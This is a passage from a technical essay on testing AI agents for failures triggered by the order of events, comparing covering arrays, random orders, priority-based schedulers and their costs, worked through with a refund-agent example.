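Differences in computing resources can also be mistaken for agent failures. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources. Every order in an array should therefore run with the same resources.

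A run can be replayed only if it was saved in enough detail. NIST notes that public logs from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, let outsiders later measure the effect of a loophole involving version histories.

Testing the oracle before the agent runs takes less compute. Chen's audit includes known-answer checks, in which a run that achieves nothing must fail and the reference solution must pass. For the refund, a tester could script one agent that does nothing, one that always releases the cheque and one that acts correctly. Running all three through the ten tests gives 30 verdicts without calling a model. The oracle should fail the first agent in all ten tests, the second in five and the third in none.

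Chen also planted faults in the grading code to test whether the full set of eight checks would detect them. The checks detected 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and test environment that demonstrably changed the grader's behaviour. All three misses involved the same fault, which made the grader hide its own errors.

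## Repeated runs and the cost of a test suite

Even a perfect oracle can catch only failures that happen during a test. The fifth premise, that a failure happens every time the order of events that triggers it occurs, is often false for agents.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished their task in some runs but not in others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an agent whose scores on the same office task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run started from an identical environment. Scores vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely next word. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on programming tasks and found that single-run scores at this setting had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points.

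In the customer-service benchmark by Banerjee and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 85.5% of tasks on average over three rounds, and 78.2% in all three. If every task had the same 85.5% chance of passing in each round, only about 63% would have passed all three. So the agent probably handles most tasks consistently, and a minority of tasks cause most of the variation.

### The chance of seeing a failure

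Call a run a covering run if its events arrive in the *t*-way order that triggers the failure. If the agent fails each covering run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, it passes all *r* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ʳ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ.

| Failure rate under the order | Chance of seeing it in one covering run | In three covering runs | Covering runs needed for a 95% chance |
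|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 299 |

For rare failures, the last column is close to 3/*p*.

An ordinary array guarantees only that each order appears in at least one test. For ten events at strength 3, NIST's array has 14 tests. If the agent fails 30% of the time under an order that appears in only one of them, running the array nine times gives a 96% chance of seeing the failure. That takes 14 × 9 = 126 runs. The smallest known array has nine tests, which reduces the total to 81 runs.

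Passing all nine covering runs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent that fails 10% of the time under that order would still pass all nine 39% of the time.

It's better to run the whole array once and then start again than to run the first test nine times before moving on to the second. Companies sometimes update a model without notice. If that happens halfway through, running the array in full passes means the update affects every order about equally, so it's less likely to be mistaken for an effect of order.

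### Giving every order the same number of chances

NIST's ten-test array for the refund covers some orders more often than others. Of the 120 three-way orders, 52 occur in one test, 56 in two and 12 in three. If an order triggers a failure 30% of the time, a single pass through the array therefore has a 30% to 66% chance of exposing it, depending on how many tests contain that order.

In a perfect sequence covering array, every *t*-way order has the same multiplicity, λ. Each test puts any *t* events in one of their *t*! orders, so the array has λ × *t*! tests. At strength 3, that is six tests for each run that covers a given order.

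Gentle and Wanless (2022), in *On Perfect Sequence Covering Arrays*, print an array for seven events with a multiplicity of two. Removing one event leaves a perfect array for the refund:

| Test | Order in which the events reach the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | identity, payment, stock, address, notice, approval |
| 2 | payment, approval, notice, identity, address, stock |
| 3 | stock, notice, identity, approval, payment, address |
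| 4 | address, identity, approval, notice, stock, payment |
| 5 | notice, address, payment, stock, approval, identity |
| 6 | approval, stock, address, payment, identity, notice |
| 7 | identity, notice, stock, address, payment, approval |
| 8 | payment, address, notice, identity, approval, stock |
| 9 | stock, payment, identity, approval, notice, address |
| 10 | address, stock, approval, notice, identity, payment |
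| 11 | notice, approval, payment, stock, address, identity |
| 12 | approval, identity, address, payment, stock, notice |

Every 3-way order occurs in exactly two tests. For example, the approval, the address change and the notice arrive in that order in tests 6 and 12. This array also happens to put each event in each position exactly twice, so it can expose some position effects that NIST's array would miss.

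The perfect array has 12 tests and the smallest ordinary array has eight, but the perfect array needs fewer runs once the tester wants repeats. It covers every order of three events twice in 12 runs, while the eight-test array needs two passes, or 16 runs, to guarantee the same. Na, Jedwab and Li (2022), in *A group-based structure for perfect sequence covering arrays*, show that perfect arrays for five, six or seven events at strength 3 exist for every multiplicity (the number of times each order is covered) of two or more. Covering every order in the refund nine times therefore takes 54 runs, compared with 72 for the eight-test array and 90 for NIST's.

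Perfect arrays become much harder to find as the number of events grows. The table gives the sizes that follow from these two papers and the earlier results they cite:

| Events | Tests at strength 3 | Tests at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 | 12 | 48 |
| 8 | 18 | at most 432 |
| 9 | at most 24 | at most 432 |
| 10 to 12 | at most 36 | at most 432 |
| 13 | at most 42 | at most 5,616 |
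| 14 | at most 42 | at most 120,960 |
| 20 | at most 576 | at most 120,960 |

"At most" means that an array of this size exists, but a smaller one might too.

Some of this growth is unavoidable, because Yuster proved that a perfect array of strength 3 for *n* events needs at least *n* tests. The proof uses a table with one column for each test and one row for each of *n* chosen 2-way orders, with a 1 wherever the test contains the order. Because the array is perfect, the multiplicity determines how many 1s any two rows share. Those counts imply that no row is a linear combination of the others, and a table with *n* independent rows must have at least *n* columns.

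Perfect balance needs at least 80 tests for 80 events, although 17 are enough for ordinary coverage. Yuster gives a construction in which the number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of events, *n*. At strength 4, the lower bound is *n*(*n* − 3)/2 tests, or 405 for 30 events.

Relaxing the balance slightly doesn't help much at strength 4. Gentle (2022), in *A polynomial construction of Perfect Sequence Covering Arrays*, describes sets of tests in which most 4-way orders appear equally often. With 31 events, more than 80% of the 4-way orders do, but the set contains 372,000 tests.

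Perfect arrays are still practical for about a dozen events. With ten events at strength 4, repeating the smallest ordinary array nine times takes 495 runs and guarantees that each order of four events is covered at least nine times. The perfect array takes 432 runs and covers each order 18 times.

### Relabelling the events before each repeat

A tester can get most of this benefit from an ordinary array by randomly reassigning events to letters before each repeat. In the refund array, *a* might stand for the approval in one repeat and the stock record in the next. Every repeat still contains every 3-way order, but an order that occurs once in one repeat may occur two or three times in another.

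With NIST's ten tests and a failure rate of 30%, the chance that a relabelled repeat misses the failure is

(52 × 0.7 + 56 × 0.7² + 12 × 0.7³) / 120 = 0.57.

Six relabelled repeats of the suite, or 60 runs, give about a 97% chance of seeing the failure, whichever order of events triggers it. Without relabelling, it takes 90 runs to guarantee a 96% chance for every order.

The nine-test array for ten events benefits too. Any three events have six possible orders, so nine tests leave only three spare, and at least half of all 3-way orders occur just once. These are the options for finding a 30% failure among ten events:

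| Plan | Runs | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's 14 tests, nine times | 126 | at least 96% |
| Smallest known array of nine tests, nine times | 81 | at least 96% |
| The same nine tests, relabelled, seven times | 63 | at least 96% |
| Perfect array of 36 tests, twice | 72 | 98.6% |

Relabelling also helps with failures that involve more events than the array was designed for. NIST's ten refund tests miss the 4-way order that makes the more careful agent fail, so repeating them unchanged never tests it. Nine relabelled repeats have a 99% chance of including that order at least once. If the agent fails 30% of the time when it meets that order, the chance of seeing a failure in the nine repeats is about 70%.

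A 30% failure rate can also come from an agent that always behaves the same way when given the same order. If something else in the sequence matters, the agent may always fail in 30% of the full orders that contain the three crucial events and never fail in the rest. Repeating an identical test nine times then gives the same result each time, and the formula for independent runs is badly wrong. Relabelling instead puts the three events in new surroundings on each run.

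Random labels can break precedence constraints, for example by putting a scan before the application that runs it. In that case, the tester can generate a new valid array for each repeat by starting the greedy program from different random choices. Uniform random orders would also even out the coverage, but would not guarantee that every 3-way order occurs in each repeat.

### Finding a failure and measuring a difference

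If the oracle is right, one failed run proves that the agent can fail. Proving that it fails more often under one order than another takes far more runs. *AgentAssay* gives a formula for comparing two versions of an agent, which works equally well for two orders:

*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of runs of each order, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and β is the acceptable chance of missing a real difference. If α is 5% and β is 10%, the two *z* values from the normal distribution are 1.64 and 1.28.

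For the agent that sends money to an unapproved address in 10% of runs under one order and 30% under another, the formula gives 65 runs of each order to detect the difference. Nine runs of the worse order would usually be enough to see the agent fail. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% would take 215 runs of each order.

*AgentAssay* gives about 100 as the number of runs needed to detect a ten-point drop. That is roughly right for comparing one version with a fixed target of 90%, but too low for comparing two versions when both failure rates have to be measured.

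Moafi and Vashagh compared two fixed orders for four models on four tasks, with 30 trials of each order. The smallest statistically significant difference after correction was 37 percentage points. It came from a task about releasing software, where GPT-5.6 Terra chose the target option in 57% of runs under one order and 93% under the other.

In another task, Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 10% to 30%, the same rates as the refund agent above. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1 to +39 points). Thirty runs were too few to tell whether order had a large effect on Gemini or none at all.

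A difference smaller than 37 points can be significant when one of the rates is close to zero. In this study, a change from 0% to 27% would have been enough. This helps testers, because most agents worth deploying should rarely fail under ordinary event orders.

A tester can save runs by checking the results after each one and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* adapts a standard method for this, the sequential probability ratio test. By its formulas, distinguishing a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test needs. The method can also return "inconclusive". For example, an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs has a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%, so the tester can't yet say whether it meets a target of 85%.

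### Correcting for many comparisons

If order never mattered, 16 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time. Moafi and Vashagh therefore used the Holm correction. It ranks the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if order had no effect, from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/16, the second at most 0.05/15, and so on. The first result to exceed its limit and all those after it don't count as significant.

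Terra's difference of 37 points had the eighth smallest p-value, about 0.002, which was below the corrected limit of 0.05/9, or about 0.006. Gemini's difference of 20 points had a p-value of about 0.10, so it would not have been significant even without the correction.

The problem is worse for a covering array. With ten events, a tester could compare the runs that contain each of the 720 3-way orders with the runs that don't, but at the usual 5% level this would produce around 36 false alarms even if order made no difference. With the Holm correction, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.00007 to count as significant, and few test suites of practical size could reach that unless the effect were very large.

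It makes more sense to test first whether order matters at all, which the label shuffling described earlier can do. In the tree-planting task, Moafi and Vashagh ran 999 shuffles for each model, and none produced as much mutual information as the real labels.

The tester can then pick the worst order from half of the runs and check it in the other half. In the tree-planting data, Moafi and Vashagh selected orders using five runs of each. In the other five runs, those orders still raised the rate of the target choice, by 100 percentage points for Qwen3 and 60 for Gemini.

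Testers don't need this kind of correction when they are looking for failures. If a 3-way order makes the agent fail 30% of the time, the nine runs that cover it have a 96% chance of exposing the failure, however many other orders the array contains. A false alarm can come only from a mistake in the oracle or the environment.

### What the runs cost

The cost of a test suite is the number of tests multiplied by the number of repeats and the price of a run. Published prices vary enormously:

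| Type of run | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, cheapest priced model | $0.004 | not given here |
| Customer service, most expensive model | $0.34 | not given here |
| Customer service, average of 11 models | $0.15 | 2 minutes |
| Mixture of nine agent benchmarks | $1.84 | not given here |
| Long command-line tasks, average | $48.41 | 94 minutes |

The first two prices come from Banerjee and colleagues, who paid $2.14 for all 555 tasks with GPT-4.1 Nano and $191 with Claude Opus 5. These figures exclude the cost of the simulated customer and of the model that judges replies. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the third in *DecisionBench*, for runs on *τ-bench*. The fourth is calculated from figures in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which describes a leaderboard that cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs. The last comes from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench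 2.0* (2026).

The next table gives the cost of running NIST's arrays nine times, enough for a 96% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 30% of runs. The figures are based on the average customer-service run and the average long command-line run. The times assume that runs happen one after another.

| Events | Strength | Tests | Runs | Customer service | Long command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
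| 10 | 3 | 14 | 126 | $19, 4 hours | $6,100, 8 days |
| 30 | 3 | 26 | 234 | $35, 8 hours | $11,300, 15 days |
| 10 | 4 | 72 | 648 | $97, 21 hours | $31,400, 42 days |
| 30 | 4 | 166 | 1,494 | $224, 49 hours | $72,300, 98 days |

The smallest known arrays would reduce these figures by between a quarter and a half.

The table uses the same cost for a run with 30 events as for one with ten, which is too optimistic. If cost rises in proportion to the number of events, the longer run costs three times as much. If the model rereads its whole history at full price after each event, the cost of reading rises more than eightfold. At strength 3, going from ten events to 30 less than doubles the number of tests, so the longer runs raise the total cost more than the extra tests do.

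The price of a run makes the biggest difference:

| Change | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|
| From 10 events to 30 at strength 3, ignoring longer runs | 1.9 |
| From strength 3 to strength 4 with 10 events | 5.1 |
| From looking for 30% failures to looking for 5% failures | 6.6 |
| From the cheapest priced model to the most expensive in customer service | 89 |
| From average customer-service runs to long command-line tasks | 323 |

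A tester usually can't switch to a cheaper model, because a different model may fail under different orders of events. The harness also affects the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* mentions a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

Failed runs can also cost more than successful ones. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on tasks it didn't solve and $101 on those it did. If the same holds for order tests, the orders on which an agent fails will be the most expensive to run, and a budget based on ordinary runs will be too small.

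Cost is hardly an obstacle for the refund. Five passes through the 12-test perfect array run every 3-way order ten times. If an order causes a failure in 30% of its runs, ten runs have a 97% chance of exposing it. At $0.15 a run, the five passes cost $9 and take about two hours. For long command-line tasks, $1,000 buys only 20 runs. That is enough for one pass through the 14-test array for ten events, with six runs left to repeat any test that failed.

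## Designed orders compared with random orders and recorded runs

A tester with ten events and a budget for 126 runs could run NIST's 14-test array nine times, use 126 ordinary runs as customers produce them, or do 126 runs in random orders. People often call the last two options "random testing", but the two find very different failures. Ordinary runs mostly keep to the usual order of events, while uniform random orders give every possible order the same chance.

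### Recorded runs repeat the usual order

Suppose the manager's approval comes before the address change in 1% of the shop's real cases. A hundred recorded runs then have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing that order. Two designed tests, the second with the events of the first in reverse order, always include it.

If the agent sends the cheque to the wrong place in 30% of runs where the approval comes first, it fails in 0.3% of ordinary runs. A tester would need about 1,070 ordinary runs for a 96% chance of seeing a failure. Running the two designed tests nine times each gives the same chance with 18 runs.

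A third event widens the gap. If the policy notice comes last in only a tenth of those 1% of cases, the sequence of approval, then address, then notice occurs in one ordinary run in a thousand, compared with one in six uniformly random orders.

Burckhardt and colleagues measured a similar gap in ordinary software. They compared their own randomized scheduler with stress testing, which runs a program repeatedly under heavy load in the hope that the noise will produce an unusual order. In a program where two threads share a queue of work, they tracked 168 event pairs. Stress testing never reached more than 20% of them, and it reached no new ones after 8,192 runs. The randomized scheduler eventually reached them all. (These are probably pairs in which one event directly follows the other, because any complete run already contains half of all the relative orders.)

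Coding agents may produce even less variety. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *TomasuLLM* that fewer than 10% of turns in long coding sessions contain two or more tool calls. In the other turns, at most one result can come back.

Where the order does vary, the model itself may be the cause. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) recorded 300 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each of three multi-agent workloads. In a workload with three agents, one kind of conflict over a shared ticket appeared in only some sessions, depending on the order of the model's tool calls.

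Recorded runs show how often each order happens, which designed tests can't. A tester can count this from the logs without calling a model. If the approval comes first in 1% of logged cases, and the agent fails 30% of designed tests with that order, the failure affects about 0.3% of customers. Combining the two sources takes far fewer graded runs than waiting for the failures to appear in recorded runs.

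### Why random orders do so well

A uniformly random order contains any given 3-way order with probability 1/6, so 14 of them contain it at least once with probability 1 − (5/6)¹⁴, or 92%. For a 4-way order and 72 random orders, the probability is 95%. The arrays contain every such order of ten events, and the table shows how many a random set of the same size misses on average.

| Number of tests | Strength | Orders to cover | Missed by random orders |
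|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (smallest known array) | 3 | 720 | 140 |
| 14 (NIST's array) | 3 | 720 | 56 |
| 55 (smallest known array) | 4 | 5,040 | 485 |
| 72 (NIST's array) | 4 | 5,040 | 235 |

Compared with NIST's arrays, random orders therefore miss only the last 5% to 8% of the coverage. That last part often takes a disproportionate share of the tests. *SeqTG* (2026) examined two standard greedy generators for combinations of settings, a related problem that doesn't involve the order of events. Covering the final 10% of the combinations took about 40% of the tests.

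Missing 8% of the orders matters most if a failure happens every time its order occurs. The array loses most of its advantage when failures are intermittent. Suppose one 3-way order of the refund's six events makes the agent fail, and the tester has ten runs. The array column assumes the tester assigned the events to letters at random, so every order is equally likely to be one the array covers only once.

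| Failure rate under the order | Chance of finding it with NIST's ten tests | With ten random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 60% | 75% | 65% |
| 30% | 43% | 40% |
| 10% | 16% | 15% |

Ten tests of the refund contain the same total number of 3-way orders, counting repeats, whether the tests are designed or random. The design only changes how those orders are spread. An array avoids covering one order four times while missing another. Repeats add nothing if the failure happens every time its order occurs, but if it happens only 10% of the time, the second, third and fourth tests of that order are each almost as useful as the first.

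Random orders can even do better than an array that the tester repeats unchanged. In the example of 126 runs for ten events, suppose a failure happens in 30% of the runs containing its order. A random run has a one in six chance of containing the order, so it exposes the failure with probability 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05. The chance that at least one of 126 random runs exposes it is 1 − 0.95¹²⁶, or 99.8%. If the array contains the order in only one of its 14 tests, running the array nine times gives a 96% chance.

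This is because random orders cover each 3-way order about 21 times in 126 runs, while the repeated array covers some only nine times and others more often. The 99.8% for random orders is an average, whereas the 96% for the array is a worst case. But in 126 random orders, on average fewer than one of the 720 3-way orders would appear fewer than nine times, so random orders almost match the array's guarantee of nine covering runs.

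The same calculation for the refund can include the relabelled array:

| Plan for 90 runs | Runs that cover a given 3-way order | Chance of missing a 30% failure |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten tests, nine times, unchanged | 9, 18 or 27 | 1.8% on average, 4.0% at worst |
| 90 random orders | usually 11 to 19 | 1.0% |
| NIST's ten tests, nine times, relabelled | usually 13 to 17 | 0.6% |

Random orders also don't require the tester to guess the right strength. Repeating NIST's ten tests unchanged never covers most of the 4-way orders. Ninety random orders have a 98% chance of containing any given 4-way order, and they also put every event last many times.

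### When the guarantee is still worth having

An array is clearly better when runs are scarce and failures are consistent, as harness faults often are. For ten events, the smallest known array has nine tests and is certain to expose any consistent fault that depends on three events. A tester needs about 53 random orders for a 95% chance of covering all 720 3-way orders. At $48 a run, the price of the long command-line tasks in the previous section, the random orders cost about $2,500 and the array costs about $430.

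Prerequisites can make some valid 3-way orders much rarer than one in six, which is another reason to design the tests. In the example of a 20-step procedure that the customer can cancel at any point, 21 designed tests cover all 21 possible orders. With 21 random choices from the same orders, repeats allowed, there is a 36% chance of missing the cancellation between steps 7 and 8.

The guarantee also helps when a tester has to show somebody else what the tests covered. Random orders can still help here, because the tester can count their coverage afterwards and fill the gaps with a greedy program.

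For independent events, a relabelled array is slightly better than random orders in both refund comparisons above. But if failures are intermittent and the budget allows dozens of runs, the improvement is so small that random orders are a reasonable choice for a tester who doesn't want to find or generate an array.

### A trial with multiple-choice questions

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied a sequence covering array to a language model, treating the four answer options of a multiple-choice question as the events. For each question, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose an answer with the options in their original order, and then in each of the six orders of the strength-3 array for four events. They flagged the question if any of the six answers differed from the answer given for the original order.

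The questions came from eight subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The share of flagged questions ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. The model answered 21% of the algebra questions correctly in their original order, which is no better than guessing among four options. A model that is guessing will change its answer under almost any set of reorderings.

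Chandrasekaran and colleagues then compared the six orders with all 23 possible reorderings. OpenAI's daily request limits stopped this comparison for four subjects. In the other four, the six orders flagged between 78% (US foreign policy) and 100% (algebra) as many questions as the full set did. In business ethics, for example, the six orders flagged 63 questions and the full set flagged 70.

This shows that testing six orders can reveal most of what testing 23 reveals, but it doesn't show that the six need to form an array. If a question's answer changes under five of the 23 reorderings, six reorderings picked at random will include at least one of the five 82% of the time. The trial didn't include a random baseline, but the researchers could calculate one from the answers they already have by repeatedly drawing six of the 23 reorderings at random.

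Chandrasekaran and colleagues also didn't subtract repeat variation, although they noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same order. If a model ignores order but departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, six reorderings would flag it on about 30% of questions, and 23 would flag it on about 71%. They suggest covering each order several times in future work, which is what a perfect sequence covering array does.

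A second comparison counted only questions where at least half of the reorderings changed the answer. The array flagged slightly more of these questions than the full set did, which the researchers describe as slightly better performance. But the full set is their standard for judging the array, so the extra questions are more likely to be errors. A small sample can easily show a share above 50% when the true share is slightly below it.

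The array's gaps in position matter here too. If the correct answer is option A and the array never puts A third, these tests won't detect the model's tendency to overlook the third option.

The trial was also very different from agent testing. It used a long-superseded model that had to reply with a single token, and nothing happened between one option and the next. No published study appears to have used a sequence covering array to test a multi-step agent.

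The closest work controls some orders without trying to cover them all. Zeng and colleagues wrote release conditions by hand for 200 tasks. All nine agents they tested completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one (26.0% on average) than when they arrived together (29.7%). *AsyncTool* (2026) simulates slow tools whose results can arrive out of order while an agent works on several tasks. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) generates valid sequences of calls and tries to vary which call follows which.

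### Random priorities for events that depend on each other

Uniform random orders are easy to draw when the events are independent. When some events have to wait for others, testers often use a random walk, which repeatedly picks at random among the events that could happen next. This can make some orders much more likely than others.

At each point in the 20-step procedure, a random walk chooses the next step or the cancellation with equal probability. The cancellation comes between steps 7 and 8 in one run out of 256, and between steps 19 and 20 in about one run out of a million.

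Burckhardt and colleagues designed probabilistic concurrency testing, or PCT, to avoid this problem. It makes only a few random choices in each run:

1. Give each thread a random priority.
2. Pick *d* − 1 random points among the *k* steps of the run, where *d* is the depth of the bug, the number of ordering constraints it needs.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. At each chosen point, move the current thread to a priority below all the starting ones.

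With *n* threads, a single run finds any bug of depth *d* with probability at least

1 / (*n* · *k*^(*d* − 1)).

The factor 1/*n* is the chance that the thread that must run late starts with the lowest priority. Each factor 1/*k* is the chance that one of the chosen points falls on the right step.

The cancellation has to come after step 7 and before step 8, so this ordering has depth 2. The procedure and the customer count as two threads, with 21 steps in all. The procedure has the higher priority half the time, and the single change point is equally likely to fall on any of the 21 steps, so the chance of producing this ordering is 1/42. The chance is the same for a cancellation between steps 19 and 20.

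The bound is a worst case, and many bugs are much easier to find because several different points would expose them. Burckhardt and colleagues ran six programs with known bugs a million times with each method:

| Program | Depth | Stress testing | Random delays | PCT | PCT's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 1 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-LU | 1 | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-Barnes | 1 | 0.7% | 1% | 49% | 50% |
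| Pbzip2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

The result for Splash-Barnes is slightly below the guarantee because the actual program sometimes adjusts priorities to stop a thread from waiting forever.

PCT would add nothing to the original refund example. The six events are independent, so each is its own thread, and giving the threads random priorities produces a uniform random order. PCT becomes useful when events form chains, for example when several subagents each send a series of messages.

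To use it, a harness would have to hold all pending events and release the one with the highest priority. Zeng and colleagues' controller already holds and releases subagent results, so this is feasible. The harness would also need to assign each event to a chain without knowing beforehand what the agent will do.

*Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) solves a similar problem for systems in which computers exchange messages. Its method sorts events into chains as they appear. Each run has a guaranteed chance of at least 1 / (*w*² · *n*^(*d* − 1)) of finding a failure of depth *d*, where *w* is the largest number of events that can be waiting at once and *n* is now the total number of events. For an agent with 20 events per run, at most four of them waiting at once, and a failure of depth 2, the guaranteed chance is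 one in 320. If the failure also shows only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about one in 1,070, which is too low to be much use alone.

A strict priority rule can also keep lower-priority events from ever running. This happened in one of Ozkan and colleagues' test programs, where new messages kept joining the highest-priority chain. An agent that keeps checking whether the manager has replied could cause the same problem if the harness always delivers the answer to its check first. Zeng and colleagues' limit on how long the controller can hold a result would prevent this.

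Ordering events by priority doesn't always find more bugs than a random walk. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, the random walk produced inconsistent elections in 12 of 1,000 runs, and Ozkan and colleagues' method produced them in 26 to 42, depending on its settings. But in a small storage program, the random walk triggered bugs in 23% of runs and their method in 11%. Their method also found a known bug in the Cassandra database that the random walk missed, but only once in 1,000 runs at each of two settings, so chance could explain the difference.

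A larger comparison gives a similarly mixed picture. Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026), in *REINS*, gave six methods five hours on each of a set of multithreaded programs:

| Method | Bugs found in 52 programs with one bug each | Injected bugs found, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 35 | 439 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 44 | 413 |
| PCT, depth 10 | 43 | 489 |
| RFF, which learns from earlier runs | 47 | 645 |
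| SURW, which samples selected interleavings evenly | 46 | 731 |
| REINS, guided by a language model | 48 | 769 |

PCT easily beat the random walk on the first set of programs, but at depth 3 it found fewer of the injected bugs. Zhang and colleagues' own method did best on both sets. It has a language model read the code, guess which few events could cause trouble if they happened in a certain order, and ask the scheduler to run them in that order. The scheduler orders the rest at random. For the refund, a model that had read the shop's policy might well suggest putting the approval before the address change.

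Because of these guesses, the guided method took a hundred to a thousand times as long as the others on the 52 smaller programs, although it needed far fewer runs. The extra time would be worthwhile for agents whose runs cost $48 each, but not for tests that cost a fraction of a cent.

### Hitting families and events that change during the run

*Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* uses the name "hitting family" for the kind of array described earlier, which covers every *t*-way order that the prerequisites allow. Unlike PCT, a hitting family guarantees coverage after a fixed number of tests, but the tester has to know all the events and their prerequisites beforehand.

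This is a problem even for web pages. In one example from the paper, an image may finish loading before the page contains the text that the image's script is supposed to change. A programmer fixes this by making the script retry every ten milliseconds. The number of events then depends on when the text appears, so a list of events from one run may be wrong for the next.

Agents create events in the same way. If a careful refund agent reads an early approval and asks the manager to approve again, a second approval arrives that wasn't in the plan. The paper suggests recording one run, building a hitting family from its events, and imposing each order as far as possible. The tester loses the guarantee but still gets a varied set of orders. The paper also suggests building the family while the program runs, which the researchers left for future work.

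The size of the family can also be a problem. The researchers recorded the events on 24 company websites, and most had one very long chain, as an agent's run does when each step waits for the previous one. A simple construction at strength 3 needed about 147,000 orders for the 24 sites together. The researchers then looked for races, which are pairs of events that use the same piece of data when at least one of them changes it. Varying the order of only the events in these pairs reduced the total to about 14,000.

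### Skipping orders that make no difference

The last step is a simple form of partial-order reduction. If two neighbouring events commute, the tester needs to run only one of their two orders. Orders that differ only by a series of such swaps form a group, and one test from each group is enough.

The saving depends heavily on which events commute. For the refund, the possibilities include:

| What commutes | Groups of orders to test |
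|---|---|
| Nothing | 720 |
| The payment record and the stock record | 600 |
| The three lookups, with each other | 384 |
| The three lookups, with every other event | 6 |

The third row follows from the six possible orders of the address change, the notice and the approval. Each of the three lookups can fall into any of the four gaps before, between or after those events, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 groups.

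If the assumption behind the last row is correct, six tests cover everything that could matter, including failures that depend on all six events, which no array of strength 3 can guarantee. But the assumption is doubtful for a language model. The three lookups commute in the shop's software because they don't change the database, but their order still changes the prompt the model reads. In the tree-planting experiment, none of the four reports changed any data, yet their order often changed the decision.

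A harness can make events commute by sorting them. If it collects the events that have arrived since the last model call and always presents them in the same sequence, the model receives the same prompt regardless of the order in which they arrived. The tester can then safely treat those arrival orders as one test case, provided that the deployed harness also sorts events.

For tool calls, a harness would also need a record of what each call reads and writes. Yu and colleagues built such a record to make coding agents faster. Their system predicts an agent's next tool calls and runs them early in private copies of its files. It keeps the result only if the agent then makes the same call and the files the call read haven't changed. In 4,010 audited checks, it never accepted a result it should have rejected.

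In one series of six calls, the record showed that the longest chain in which each call had to wait for the previous one was four calls long. A test harness could use the same record to decide which calls commute. Some calls leave no reliable trace, for example because they can't be undone, and the system runs these in their normal order. A tester should likewise assume that such calls don't commute with any others.

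### An experiment at equal cost

Comparing these methods directly on agents would be affordable. An experimenter could take a task with six independent events, such as the refund, and run each of the 720 orders ten times. At the average customer-service price of $0.15 per run, these 7,200 runs would cost $1,080. They would take ten days if run one after another, but most could run in parallel.

The results form a lookup table with ten outcomes for every order. The experimenter can then simulate any method without calling the agent again, by taking the orders the method would choose and drawing a stored outcome for each without replacement. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often each method finds a failure with 10, 30 or 90 runs.

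Live trials would need far more runs. In a suite of ten runs with a failure rate of 30%, the relabelled array finds the failure 43% of the time, compared with 40% for random orders. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 4,000 separate suites of each kind, or 80,000 runs in total.

The experimenter should compare at least these methods:

- orders drawn with the frequencies in the shop's own logs
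- uniform random orders
- NIST's ten tests, repeated unchanged and relabelled
- the 12-test perfect array
- the six orders that remain if the lookups commute with everything
- orders that a language model suggests after reading the policy

The budget should be in dollars, so that it includes the last method's reading costs and the full cost of expensive failed runs. The score should be the number of distinct causes found, because a method that triggers the same mistake 20 times has found only one cause. Someone who doesn't know which method chose each order should identify the causes from the trajectories.

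Some tasks should contain planted faults, such as a harness that loses the notice if it arrives after the address change, to check whether the methods perform as the calculations predict. The natural failures matter more, because nobody yet knows how many events they usually involve or how consistently they happen. Testing three agents on ten tasks would produce 30 tables and cost about $32,000.

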